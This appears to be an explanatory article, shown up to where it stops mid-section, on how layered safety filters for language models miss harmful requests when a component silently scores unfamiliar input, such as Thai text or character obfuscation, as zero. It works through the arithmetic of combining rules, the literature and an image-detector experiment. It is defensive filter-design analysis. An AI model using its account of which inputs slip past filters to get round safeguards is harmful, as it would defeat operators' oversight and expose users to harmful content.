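# Silent abstention in layered AI safety filters: what happens when a component scores an unfamiliar input as zero

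## How layered safety filters combine their parts, and what a zero can mean

A safety filter is software that checks what people send to a language model, or what the model sends back, and stops content that breaks the operator's policy. Operators usually build a filter from several layers. Each layer examines the input and returns a score or a verdict, and a combining rule turns those results into a decision to block or allow. Sometimes a layer receives an input it was never built for, such as a request in a language missing from its word lists or training data. Many layers then return zero, as they do for harmless text, so the filter records a clean result even though no real assessment took place. This is called silent abstention. How much harmful content it lets through depends on how the filter combines its layers.

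### What the layers do

The simplest kind is a rule layer, which matches fixed words or patterns. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor* is a programming tutorial that builds a small working filter in the style of Google's hosted Model Armor service. The filter's rule layer has six banned phrases, such as "create malware", and seven patterns typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. All thirteen are in English. The check takes under a millisecond, and anyone who asks why the filter blocked a request can be shown the phrase that matched.

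A guard model is a model trained to label prompts, responses or agent actions as safe or unsafe. Small ones are classifiers that output a number between 0 and 1. Larger ones, such as Meta's Llama Guard series, are language models. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), they write whether the content is safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, which categories it violates. A written label has no score, so *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for local linguistic contexts, derives one from the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer.

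The judge is a general language model that is given the text of a policy and prompted to decide whether content breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy. It learns an approximation of the policy the labellers followed by training on thousands of labelled examples. The judge also often covers more languages, because it is a general model. But it is slow. The tutorial estimates 200 to 800 milliseconds for a judge and 5 to 20 for a small classifier, so designers call the judge as rarely as they can.

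*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that passes content *y* if its score *S(y)* is at or below a threshold *τ* and withholds it otherwise. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. A filter that stops 90 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 1,000 harmless ones has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. Anthropic's figures, summarised in *Exstill* (2026), illustrate this trade-off. A classifier on the model's output helped cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

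Both rates are averages over a set of test inputs, so 95% recall on English prompts is little evidence of high recall on Thai ones. An input is unfamiliar to a layer if it is unlike those the layer was built or trained for. Researchers call such inputs "out-of-distribution".

### One request in two languages

Suppose an operator uses the tutorial's rules and thresholds, with a guard model trained mostly on English and a judge that handles English and Thai equally well. Someone types "how to make a bomb", and the rule layer blocks it immediately because the phrase is on its list. Someone else asks the same question without using a listed phrase, and the guard model returns, say, 0.7. The tutorial labels scores from 0.50 to 0.85 UNCERTAIN, so the request goes to the judge, which blocks it.

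If the same question arrives in Thai, none of the English patterns can match, so the rule layer returns ALLOW with the reason "No rule violations" and a confidence of 1.0. The guard model processes a script that hardly occurs in its training data and returns a score of, say, 0.03. The code turns any score below 0.50 into ALLOW, with a confidence of 0.97 in the tutorial's basic version and 1.0 in its extended one. The judge is the only layer that could catch the request, but it never receives it because it runs only when the result is UNCERTAIN.

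The tutorial doesn't run this test, and the 0.03 is an assumption. A guard model might instead return a high score for text in a strange script. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) reports errors in both directions when users' requests to AI agents were translated. Some small guards missed more attacks, mid-sized ones tended to block more harmless steps, and the strongest models barely changed. But once the score is low, the code determines everything that happens next.

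### Ways of combining the results

The simplest rule blocks an input if any layer flags it. A similar rule takes the highest score among the layers and compares it with the threshold. Under either rule, a zero from one layer can't cancel an alarm from another, so both are fairly tolerant of silent abstention, but they produce more false positives. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images that once used the highest score and was then only as precise as the component that raised the most false alarms.

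Averaging dampens that problem. In a fixed weighted combination, the filter multiplies each layer's score by a constant weight and adds the results. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a multilingual defence against hostile prompts, computes

*S* = *w*₁*P*<sub>C</sub> + *w*₂*R* + *w*₃*P*<sub>Z</sub>

where *P*<sub>C</sub> is a classifier's confidence that the prompt is harmful, *R* is the prompt's similarity to known attacks, and *P*<sub>Z</sub> is a probability from a general model of textual entailment. The filter blocks when *S* reaches a threshold, and sends the prompt to a human reviewer when *S* lands near the threshold or the modules disagree. Here a zero does count. A layer that couldn't assess the prompt adds nothing to the sum, its weight is still reserved for it, and the other layers have to score higher to reach the same threshold.

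In a cascade, an early layer's result decides whether later layers receive the input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, traces the design to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 object detector used a first layer that needed little computation to discard most of the negative examples. The large AI companies now screen traffic in a similar way. At Anthropic, *Exstill* reports, a linear probe (a very small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input) screens everything and passes what it flags to a stronger combination of classifiers. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, then has a reasoning model review that content against a detailed taxonomy. It describes the small classifiers as "high-recall", which they need to be because later layers can't correct a miss by the first. A zero from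 an early layer can therefore end the screening, whereas in a weighted sum it would only lower the total.

Finally, a designer can train another model to turn the layers' scores into a decision. That model can learn to treat a missing score as a separate case, provided that its training data included missing scores in roughly the way they occur in use.

### Where a zero comes from

Sometimes a layer produces no result because a call times out or a file won't decode, and the code substitutes a number. Singh and colleagues found that every detector in their system had originally returned 0.0 on a decoding error, and on that scale 0.0 meant "confidently real". The tutorial's code has a similar fault. It looks up a classifier's score by label name and substitutes 0 if the label is missing. For the prompt-injection detector, the Python code looks for a label called LABEL_1 and the TypeScript code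 looks for INJECTION. If the installed model uses a different name, the detector scores every prompt as zero without raising an error. The classifiers also process only the first 512 characters of a prompt, while the filter lets through up to 4,096, so harmful text after the first 512 can reach the main model without being classified.

Ordinary code can report timeouts, exceptions, missing labels and cut-off text. *HydroJEV* (2026), a cascade that screens water networks for attacks and faults, never counts a failed call to the fast model as benign and always sends it to review.

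Other zeros come from a layer that ran correctly but found nothing to match, as when English patterns are applied to Thai text. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured something similar in filters for web attacks. In 80% of authentication bypass attacks, its rule set gave every request a score of zero, the same score it gives most benign traffic. With that rule set as the first stage, the cascade escalated 29% of those attacks, compared with at least 89% of each attack family in the main held-out test.

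When a rule layer finds no match, the text may be harmless, or the layer's patterns may not cover it. If the patterns were written for English, a non-match is weak evidence that an English prompt is harmless but no evidence about a Thai prompt, and the layer outputs the same value for both. Adding a check on language or script would separate many of these cases, since whoever wrote the patterns knows which languages they cover.

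The hardest zeros to deal with are confident low scores that a trained model gives to text far from its training data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes GuardChain, a three-stage cascade of pattern rules, a lightweight classifier and a larger neural model. By default, a stage allows a prompt that scores below 0.35, blocks one above 0.65 and escalates anything between. The lightweight classifier works from word frequencies and gives almost no weight to words absent from its training sources. In a test on 3,196 attacks from five collections kept out of training, it rated 2,307 (72.2%) benign with enough confidence to skip escalation. These attacks came from standard English-language collections, so the effect doesn't require a foreign language.

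GuardChain could escalate doubtful cases, but that didn't help with those prompts, because the decision to escalate depends on the same score that was wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that let a model return no prediction. It separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the model can't reliably recover the right answer, from novelty rejection, for inputs too dissimilar to anything in the training set. A score near the middle of the scale can signal ambiguity, but detecting novelty calls for a comparison with the training data, which a separate component in front of the model can make. Without some such addition, the layer's output shows a successful run even when the input is unfamiliar.

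### Silent and explicit abstention

The alternative to silent abstention is explicit abstention, in which a layer reports that it did not or could not assess the input, using an output that can't be mistaken for a score. This is a small formal change. In the survey's notation, a model with a reject option returns either an ordinary label or ∅, a symbol outside the set of labels. Research on this approach goes back to 1970. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes its drawback. The more confidence a designer requires before accepting a prediction, the more inputs the model rejects, and someone has to deal with those inputs.

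Tools in other fields already record abstention separately from other results. Snorkel, which labels training data with many small rules, has a rule output −1 when it abstains, a value that belongs to no class. In its commercial version, described in Snorkel AI's *Introduction to labeling functions (LFs)*, a rule returns UNKNOWN whenever an item doesn't meet its conditions. VirusTotal runs files past many antivirus engines, and its *File Analyses* documentation lists separate results for "harmless", "undetected" (the engine gives no verdict), "type-unsupported", "timeout" and "failure". A filter that stored all five as zero would lose these distinctions. But separate labels only help with problems that something in the system can detect. For example, an engine that wrongly rates a malicious file harmless still returns "harmless".

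The receiving code also has to act on the label. In the tutorial, the judge can itself return UNCERTAIN, but the input-side code checks only for BLOCK, so a prompt that the judge labels UNCERTAIN gets through. On the output side, the tutorial treats UNCERTAIN as BLOCK.

"Abstention" has another meaning in research on language models. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, defines it as "the refusal to answer a query". Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, use the word more narrowly. In their usage, a chatbot abstains when it lacks a sound basis for an answer and refuses when answering would be unsafe. In either case, the chatbot withholds an answer and the user can see that it did. A filter layer's abstention is instead a value that one program passes to another, and when the abstention is silent, the content usually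 goes through.

Languages are the clearest source of unfamiliar input, but images, file types and encodings cause the same problem. Singh and colleagues list truncated files, unsupported colour formats and images of extreme shape among the inputs a deployed detector has to handle. Majhi and colleagues disguised English attacks by swapping letters for digits, scrambling characters and inserting invisible ones. The recall of Gemma-2-2B, a language model they had fine-tuned as a guard, fell from 97% to 56%, while that of a lightweight tree-based classifier fell only from 96% to 94%. On attacks from held-out collections, Gemma did better, with a recall of 67% against the classifier's 26%. An input that defeats one layer may be routine for the next, so each layer needs its own list of unfamiliar inputs.

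## What the arithmetic of combination predicts

When a layer in a weighted sum returns zero for an input it can't assess, the weights and the threshold alone determine how much higher the other layers have to score to reach it.

### A zero in a weighted sum

Let layer *i* return a score *s*ᵢ between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful), and let the weights *w*ᵢ sum to 1. The filter blocks an input when

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ ≥ *t*

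where *t* is the blocking threshold. Now let layers with a total weight of *W* return zero because they can't assess the input. The remaining layers have a total weight of 1 − *W*. If *A* is their weighted average score, then *S* = (1 − *W*)*A*, and the filter blocks only if

*A* ≥ *t* / (1 − *W*)

The remaining layers' average score can't exceed 1, so *S* can't exceed 1 − *W*. Once *W* is greater than 1 − *t*, the filter can't block the input even if every remaining layer returns the highest possible score. The table shows what the remaining layers must average for the filter to block the input.

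| Weight of the layers returning zero (*W*) | *t* = 0.3 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.833 | impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | impossible | impossible |

Raising the threshold to avoid blocking harmless users also makes the filter easier to disable. At a threshold of 0.7, zeros from layers holding just over 30% of the weight are enough to disable it. Spreading the weight over more layers helps only if they don't fail on the same inputs. If three English-only layers with weights of 0.2 each score a Thai prompt as zero, the effect is the same as a zero from one layer with a weight of 0.6.

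### A worked example

A hypothetical filter has a threshold of 0.5 and two layers, an English-only classifier with weight 0.4 and a judge with weight 0.6. The classifier gives every harmful English input at least 0.5 and every harmless one at most 0.3. The judge works equally well in English and Thai, with scores spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 for harmful inputs and from 0 to 0.6 for harmless ones, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

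In English, this filter makes no mistakes. The lowest total a harmful input can get is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is just enough to block it. The highest total for a harmless input is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48.

In Thai, the classifier returns zero, so the total is 0.6 times the judge's score. The total reaches 0.5 only if the judge's score is at least 0.83. Only the top third of its scores for harmful inputs are that high, so recall falls from 100% to 33%. The judge hasn't become any worse, and it still gives every harmful Thai input at least 0.5. The false-positive rate stays at zero, so an operator who looks only at complaints about wrongly blocked messages won't notice the drop in recall.

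### Renormalisation and its cost

The obvious repair is renormalisation, which divides the weighted sum by the total weight of the layers that did not abstain. In the example, the filter divides 0.6 times the judge's score by 0.6, so the combined score equals the judge's score. Every harmful Thai input then scores at least 0.5, so recall returns to 100%.

But harmless Thai inputs with judge scores between 0.5 and 0.6 are now blocked too. They make up a sixth of harmless Thai inputs, so the false-positive rate rises from 0 to about 17%. In English, the classifier's low scores kept such inputs below the threshold. Renormalisation stops the classifier's zero on Thai inputs from counting as evidence of safety, but it can't supply the real evidence that a working classifier would have provided.

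Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common harmful inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 Thai inputs are harmful.

| Treatment of the classifier's missing score | Judge score needed to block | Harmful inputs caught (of 100) | Harmless inputs blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.83 | 33 | 0 |
| Count it as 0.1, an assumed average over ordinary traffic | 0.77 | 47 | 0 |
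| Renormalise | 0.50 | 100 | 1,650 |
| Use a cut-off chosen from Thai test data | 0.60 | 80 | 0 |

Renormalisation catches 67 more harmful inputs and blocks 1,650 harmless ones, about 25 for each extra catch. Many operators would reject that trade-off. The last row shows that the original zero was also a bad choice, since a judge cut-off of 0.60 would have caught 80 harmful inputs without blocking any harmless ones. However, the operator needs labelled Thai examples to find that cut-off.

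Renormalising gives the same decisions as keeping the zero and lowering the threshold from *t* to *t*(1 − *W*), here from 0.5 to 0.3. It also gives the same decisions as replacing each missing score with *t*. So in a weighted sum the threshold is the neutral score, which leaves the decision to the other layers, while a zero moves the sum as far towards "safe" as that layer can.

Renormalisation can also let a layer with a weight of only 0.05 set the filter's final score, if no other layer reports. A quorum rule avoids this by giving no automatic verdict unless a minimum number of distinct layers have reported. Singh and colleagues tested such a rule on their image detector. With a quorum of two, the example filter would send all 10,000 Thai inputs for review.

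### The same example under other rules

The next table compares several rules for combining the same two layers. In the cascade, an input reaches the judge only if the classifier scores it at 0.5 or more, and the judge then uses a blocking threshold of 0.5.

| Combining rule | English recall | English false positives | Thai recall | Thai false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, zero counted | 100% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
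| Weighted sum, renormalised | 100% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| Highest score | 100% | 17% | 100% | 17% |
| Lowest score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cascade, classifier first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Added log-odds, abstention counted as 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

Under the highest-score rule, or a rule that blocks on any match, a zero matters only when the input is harmful and no other layer catches it. The example has no such inputs because the judge catches every harmful one. In practice, a specialised layer may be the only one that recognises, say, a local code word for a drug, and if that layer returns zero, the filter misses the input. The rule also blocks 17% of harmless English inputs, whereas renormalisation causes false positives only where the classifier abstains.

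In a cascade, recall can't exceed the share of harmful inputs that the first layer blocks or passes to the next layer. For Thai that share is zero, so a better judge would not raise recall.

Majority voting falls in between. Suppose three layers each flag 80% of harmful inputs independently, and the filter blocks an input when at least two layers flag it. Recall is 89.6%. If one layer returns a silent zero, both of the others have to flag the input, and recall drops to 64%. If two layers return silent zeros, recall drops to 0%.

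Requiring every layer to agree, or multiplying their scores, gives each layer a veto. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) derived the common fixed rules from probability theory and tested them on handwritten digits. Their four classifiers were individually 90.85% to 94.77% accurate. Adding the classifiers' probabilities raised accuracy to 98.05%, while multiplying them lowered it to 84.69% because a single zero for the correct digit cancelled the support from the other three classifiers.

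One of those classifiers compared each input with stored prototypes and returned zero for all ten digits if nothing matched. This silent abstention did no harm under the sum rule, because the system chose the digit with the highest total, and adding zero to every total doesn't change their order. A safety filter, by contrast, usually compares a single total, for harm, with a fixed threshold. If each layer scored both "harmful" and "safe", and the filter compared the two totals, a layer that reported zero for both would be neutral there too.

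The derivation of the sum rule leads to the same conclusion. Kittler and colleagues write each classifier's probability for a class as *P*(1 + *δ*), where *P* is the class's prior probability and *δ* is the classifier's adjustment based on the input. The rule adds these adjustments. A classifier that gets no information from the input has *δ* = 0 and returns *P*. If it returns zero instead, *δ* is −1, far outside the small adjustments that the derivation assumes. When the two classes are equally likely beforehand, the rule amounts to averaging the probabilities and blocking when the average exceeds 0.5, and an uninformed layer should return 0.5.

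### Adding log-odds

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is positive when *p* is above 0.5, negative when it is below 0.5, and zero at 0.5. If layers provide independent evidence, a filter can add their log-odds, and a layer that contributes zero does not change the total.

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) uses a model of this kind to label training data with many small rules. Each rule returns 1 or −1 for the two classes, or 0 to abstain. Rule *i* gives a label with probability *β*ᵢ, and its label is correct with probability *α*ᵢ. The rule abstains with probability 1 − *β*ᵢ whichever class is correct, so an abstention does not change the odds between the classes. A label adds ln(*α*ᵢ/(1 − *α*ᵢ)) to the log-odds of the class it names.

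Suppose one rule with 90% accuracy votes "harmful" and a second, with 80% accuracy, abstains. If the odds start even, they become 9 to 1 that the input is harmful, a probability of 90%. If the software records the abstention as a vote for "safe", the odds fall to 9 to 4, or 69%.

The cancellation requires a rule to abstain equally often on harmful and harmless text, which many safety rules, such as lists of banned phrases, don't do. Suppose a list matches 40% of harmful English prompts and 1% of harmless ones. The probability of a non-match is then 0.60 for harmful prompts and 0.99 for harmless ones, so a non-match lowers the log-odds of harm by about 0.5. The list matches no Thai prompts, harmful or harmless, so a non-match on Thai text should leave the log-odds unchanged.

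A score of zero is neutral only if the layer reports log-odds. If the layer reports a probability of zero, converting it to log-odds gives minus infinity, which no amount of evidence from other layers can outweigh. Programmers often avoid the infinity by replacing 0 with a small number such as 0.001, which has log-odds of −6.9. The judge would then have to report a probability of 0.999 to bring the total back to even odds.

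### Declining to decide

If no single number can stand for a missing score, the filter needs another way to represent it. Researchers in several older fields have worked on this problem, and each of their solutions has a drawback.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the best rule for when a classifier should decline to decide. *Classification with Reject Option* traces the idea to a 1957 paper by Chow. Let *p* be the probability that an input is harmful, and let a wrong decision have a loss of 1 and declining a loss of *c*. The expected loss is *p* for allowing the input and 1 − *p* for blocking it. Declining has a lower expected loss than either when *p* is between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the value used in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier declines when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

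Safety filters rarely give the two kinds of error equal weight. If a missed harmful input carries a loss of 10, a wrongful block a loss of 1 and a human review a loss of 0.2, then by the same reasoning the filter should block inputs whose probability of harm is above 0.8, allow only those below 0.02, and send the rest to a reviewer.

For the Thai inputs in the example, the operator could block those with judge scores above 0.6 and send those scoring from 0.5 to 0.6 to human reviewers. The filter would block 80 of the 100 harmful inputs and no harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read 1,670 messages to find the other 20. So the false positives from renormalisation would become review work, which is better for users but may be too expensive for the operator.

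Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which may help when the estimates are moderately wrong, but not when a component confidently gives unfamiliar text a low score.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe the main ways to add a reject option to a model. A separate component in front of the model works with any model and needs no retraining, but it doesn't use the model's output and so often misses inputs the model gets wrong. A component that reads the model's output is only as good as the confidence measure it relies on. Building refusal into the model itself lets training improve both parts together, but it may require a new learning algorithm. The separate component is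 the easiest to add to existing filters, but it will also turn away unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled correctly.

### Treating the score as missing

When a value is missing from a table, statisticians ask why. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, give an example from a regional healthcare provider. Its records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although public data put the region's adult vaccination rate between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many patients had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and the provider had no record of it. Anyone using the data would read an empty field as "not vaccinated" when it only meant "not recorded".

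Zhou and colleagues model missing values by multiplying each true value by a mask that is either 1 or 0. The best predictor that receives both the mask and the resulting values stays the same when the rate of missing values changes, provided that values go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on data that are never missing. A predictor that receives only the resulting values cannot distinguish a true zero from a missing value, and the best such predictor changes with the rate.

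The damage can be surprisingly large. In one of their examples an outcome *Y* depends on two quantities, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which partly offset each other. Put numbers in as follows:

*X*₂ = −3*X*₁ + noise, and *Y* = 3*X*₁ + *X*₂ + noise

where *X*₁ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. With complete data the best prediction is 3*X*₁ + *X*₂, and its mean squared error is 1. If *X*₁ starts arriving as zero every time, the same formula has an error of 10. Ignoring the data and always guessing the average of *Y* has an error of 2. Zhou and colleagues prove that this ratio has no upper limit. Their proof concerns linear predictors and a case in which two inputs cancel out, while the layers of a safety filter usually agree, so such extreme losses are less likely there. Still, it shows that a combination fitted on complete scores can become worse than useless once silent zeros appear.

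How a filter should handle a layer's silence depends on whether that silence is related to harm. If a classifier can't read Thai and the filter detects the language, the reason for the missing score is visible and a mask is enough. But people who want to get past a filter look for inputs it can't read. Suppose 1% of inputs are harmful, and a classifier fails on 20% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. About 9% of the inputs it fails on are harmful, compared with 1% of all inputs. The missing score is then evidence of harm, and both renormalising and substituting zero discard it.

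Of the inputs the classifier can't read, 91% are harmless, and many may come from people who write in Thai. An operator who treats unreadable text as suspicious will make the service worse for them. The link between unreadable text and harm can also change as soon as attackers find a different route.

### Separating ignorance from disbelief

Evidence theory, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, assigns a separate number to ignorance. *Probability judgement* (Shafer, 2016) gives the example of a friend, Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9 and who reports that a tree limb fell on Shafer's car. If Betty is reliable, the limb fell, but if she isn't, it may or may not have fallen. Her report therefore supports a belief of 0.9 that the limb fell and a belief of 0 that it didn't. The zero means only that her report gives no reason to think the limb didn't fall.

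In a filter, each layer would divide a total of 1 between "harmful", "safe" and "either". An English-only classifier given Thai text would put the full 1 on "either". Suppose the judge puts 0.7 on "harmful", 0.1 on "safe" and 0.2 on "either". To combine two layers, the filter multiplies each share from one by each share from the other and assigns the product to whatever verdicts both allow. For example, the product of a "harmful" share and an "either" share goes to "harmful". When one share is on "harmful" and the other is on "safe", they contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards the product of contradictory shares and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule moves it to "either".

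| Classifier's report and combining rule | Harmful | Safe | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" = 1, both rules | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| "Safe" = 0.97 and "either" = 0.03, Dempster's rule | 0.065 | 0.916 | 0.019 |
| "Safe" = 0.97 and "either" = 0.03, Yager's rule | 0.021 | 0.294 | 0.685 |

If the classifier reports ignorance, the judge's assessment stays the same. If the classifier wrongly reports 0.97 for "safe", Dempster's rule produces a confident wrong answer, while Yager's rule produces a large value for "either", which could prompt the filter to call another layer or a reviewer. Yager's rule does this even when the classifier fails to detect that the input is unfamiliar, as long as another layer disagrees strongly.

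*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) uses Yager's rule to judge whether a hazard reported to a car by other vehicles is real. In simulations, the method's decision error was 0.051, against 0.162 and 0.106 for two published systems. When the evidence is inconclusive, the car can wait, because more reports arrive as it gets closer. If the evidence is still inconclusive when the car reaches the hazard, a fixed policy determines the decision, and the study counts the resulting missed hazards and needless detours. A safety filter has to answer within a second or so and gets no further reports unless the system runs another layer.

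The theory also requires independent evidence. In Shafer's example, Betty and another friend, Sally, both report a burglary after hearing a noise. If a dog could have made the noise, both may be wrong for the same reason, and multiplying their reliabilities overstates the evidence. Guard models trained on the same English data have the same problem. The theory also doesn't supply the numbers it combines, so the option of putting weight on "either" doesn't help if a classifier puts none there when it reads Thai.

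### Rules that abstain explicitly

*Data Programming* belongs to a field called weak supervision, which uses the simplest of these solutions. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) show a rule that looks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease. It returns True if the chemical comes first, False if the disease comes first, and None if the word is missing. With a one-line change, a keyword rule in a safety filter could also return None when its keyword is missing.

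A rule and the program that receives its output have to use the same convention for abstention. *Data Programming* uses −1 and 1 for the classes and 0 for abstention. *Label Augmentation with Reinforced Labeling for Weak Supervision* (2022) uses 0 and 1 for the classes and −1 for abstention. If a program using the newer convention received output from a rule written for the older one, it would count every abstention as a vote for class 0.

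Abstaining too readily also loses information. *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) includes a proof that, where several rules overlap, the error of the combined label rises if one of them abstains instead of voting. If every rule abstains on an item, weak supervision software can drop it from the training set, but a filter still has to allow the message, block it or hand it to someone.

*The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) reports what happened when this change was made to a large deployed system that finds the causes of network failures in Microsoft's Azure data centres. The system's predecessors added weighted scores from many monitoring tools and selected the component with the highest total as the cause, so they reported a faulty component even when the network wasn't at fault. Between 18% and 22% of their findings were false positives, and changing the weights to fix one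 type of failure made another type worse.

In the replacement system, engineers mark each monitoring tool as requisite, required, sufficient or optional for a given type of fault, instead of giving it a weight. If a requisite tool has no fresh data, the system abstains for that fault type. A positive result from a sufficient tool is enough to confirm the fault, while an optional tool can only support a conclusion. Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, false positives fell below 1%. Gaikwad and Pandey count every abstention as a miss, and misses fell from 10% to 1.5%. The new system also added rules about how faults spread through a network, so these results can't all be attributed to abstention. But the figures show that a system can keep abstentions rare enough to be practical, at least where engineers know in advance which tools matter for which fault.

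### How often layers return silent zeros

All these calculations assume that a layer has failed to assess an input, and they can't show how often that happens. In the worked example, let *p* be the share of harmful inputs written in languages the classifier can't read. Overall recall is then 1 − 2*p*/3. If *p* is 3%, recall is 98%, and an operator who saw only this figure would notice nothing unusual. If *p* is 60%, recall falls to 60%.

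The value of *p* depends on who uses the service, and it can change quickly, because an attacker who finds out that Thai prompts get through has no reason to send anything else. If a model gives unfamiliar text high scores instead of low ones, most of the losses calculated here won't occur.

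## A controlled test of failed components in an image-detection ensemble

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh et al., September 2026) tests several of these predictions on a working system. The team had built and deployed a detector of AI-generated images that combines several smaller detectors. They then deleted some of the smaller detectors' scores at random and, separately, gave the system files that made detectors fail. The system judges images, not harmful text, but it has the same structure as a layered safety filter that uses a trained model to combine scores.

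### The system and its original fault

The system has three detectors, which produce five scores. One detector, AIDE, runs in three versions trained on different collections of images, and each version returns its own score. The other two, Nonescape and a detector called VQGAN/Swin in the paper, return one score each. A score of 0 means "certainly real" and 1 means "certainly AI". XGBoost, a widely used program that fits many small decision trees and adds up their outputs, combines the five scores.

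In the original code, a decoding error produced a score of 0.0, which counted as a confident vote for "real". Some of these zeros also got into the combiner's training data, where they were indistinguishable from genuine low scores.

The team replaced this behaviour with what they call an abstention contract. A detector that fails must return NaN ("not a number", the standard marker for a missing numerical value) instead of a score. The combiner receives that score as missing, and the system attaches a "degraded" flag to the result. If all five scores are missing, the system raises an error and gives no verdict. This makes abstention explicit at the detector level.

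The contract covers only failures that the code can detect. The team also found that their computer's graphics processor ran AIDE incorrectly, producing wrong scores without raising an error. A separate check now catches this and moves AIDE to the main processor, where one image takes about nine seconds.

Most of the tests used 2,000 pictures of faces, half photographs and half made by StyleGAN, a 2019 image generator. With every detector working, the deployed combiner classified 94.70% of them correctly, the same share as the best AIDE version alone. The team had trained that combiner on 67,231 other images. A combiner trained on the face pictures instead, and tested on faces held out from its training, reached 98.05%.

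### Deleting scores at random

In the first experiment on missing scores, the team deleted 10%, 25% or 50% of the scores at random. They then replaced each missing score with 0, left it marked as missing, or replaced it with that detector's average score. The next table compares the resulting accuracy. For the first three columns of figures, the team trained the combiner only on complete scores. For the last column, they refitted it on data with the same gaps, handled the same way.

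| Treatment of a missing score | 10% missing | 25% missing | 50% missing | 50% missing, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with 0 | 93.25% | 83.90% | 69.65% | 90.35% |
| Leave marked as missing | 93.75% | 86.25% | 73.30% | 90.75% |
| Replace with the detector's average | 96.05% | 92.20% | 83.70% | 90.00% |

The paper describes the fixed combiner in this test as the deployed one. But the combiner's accuracy with no scores missing was 98.05%, which matches the combiner trained on the faces, so the figures probably belong to the face-trained combiner.

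Replacing missing scores with zeros gave the worst results at every rate, as the arithmetic predicts. More surprisingly, marking the scores as missing helped little, and filling in an average beat it by ten percentage points. Refitting the combiner on examples with missing scores almost removed the differences. Even zeros then gave 90% accuracy with half the scores missing.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites a theoretical basis for this, a result by Josse and colleagues that filling in missing values in a simple way works for prediction if the model trained on the filled-in data is flexible enough. A decision tree can learn to treat a score of exactly 0.0 as a special case if working detectors rarely return it. Image detectors mostly meet that condition, but a rule layer in a safety filter doesn't, because it also usually returns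 zero for harmless text.

Refitting doesn't make missing inputs harmless either. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on nine medical datasets, with the same pattern of gaps in training and testing. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With input channels dropped at a rate of 50%, AUC fell by only 0.014 and 0.017 for two models on one set of heart recordings, but by 0.075 for another model on a different set.

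The success of the averages in this test may not carry over to a safety filter. Half of the face pictures were AI-generated, so a detector's average score was fairly neutral. In a filter where 1% of traffic is harmful, the average would be close to "safe". In biometrics research, Dale, Singer and colleagues (2024) combined match scores from faces, fingerprints, irises and other sources in *To Impute or Not*, and found that filling in missing scores generally gave better recognition than leaving them out. About 30% of the records in one dataset had natural gaps, and the results there were comparable to those with simulated gaps. However, in two datasets where genuine matches made up less than 0.4% of the records, the benefit for genuine matches was much less clear until the team balanced the training data. Harmful inputs are the rare class in a filter, so filling gaps with an average taken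 over ordinary traffic would make them harder to detect.

### What the accuracy figures imply about recall

Singh and colleagues report recall for the working system, where the deployed combiner caught 96.0% of the AI-generated faces. For the tests with missing scores, they report accuracy, which counts a missed fake and a wrongly flagged photograph as equal errors. But they also give the combiner's mean output, which readers can use with the accuracy to estimate recall.

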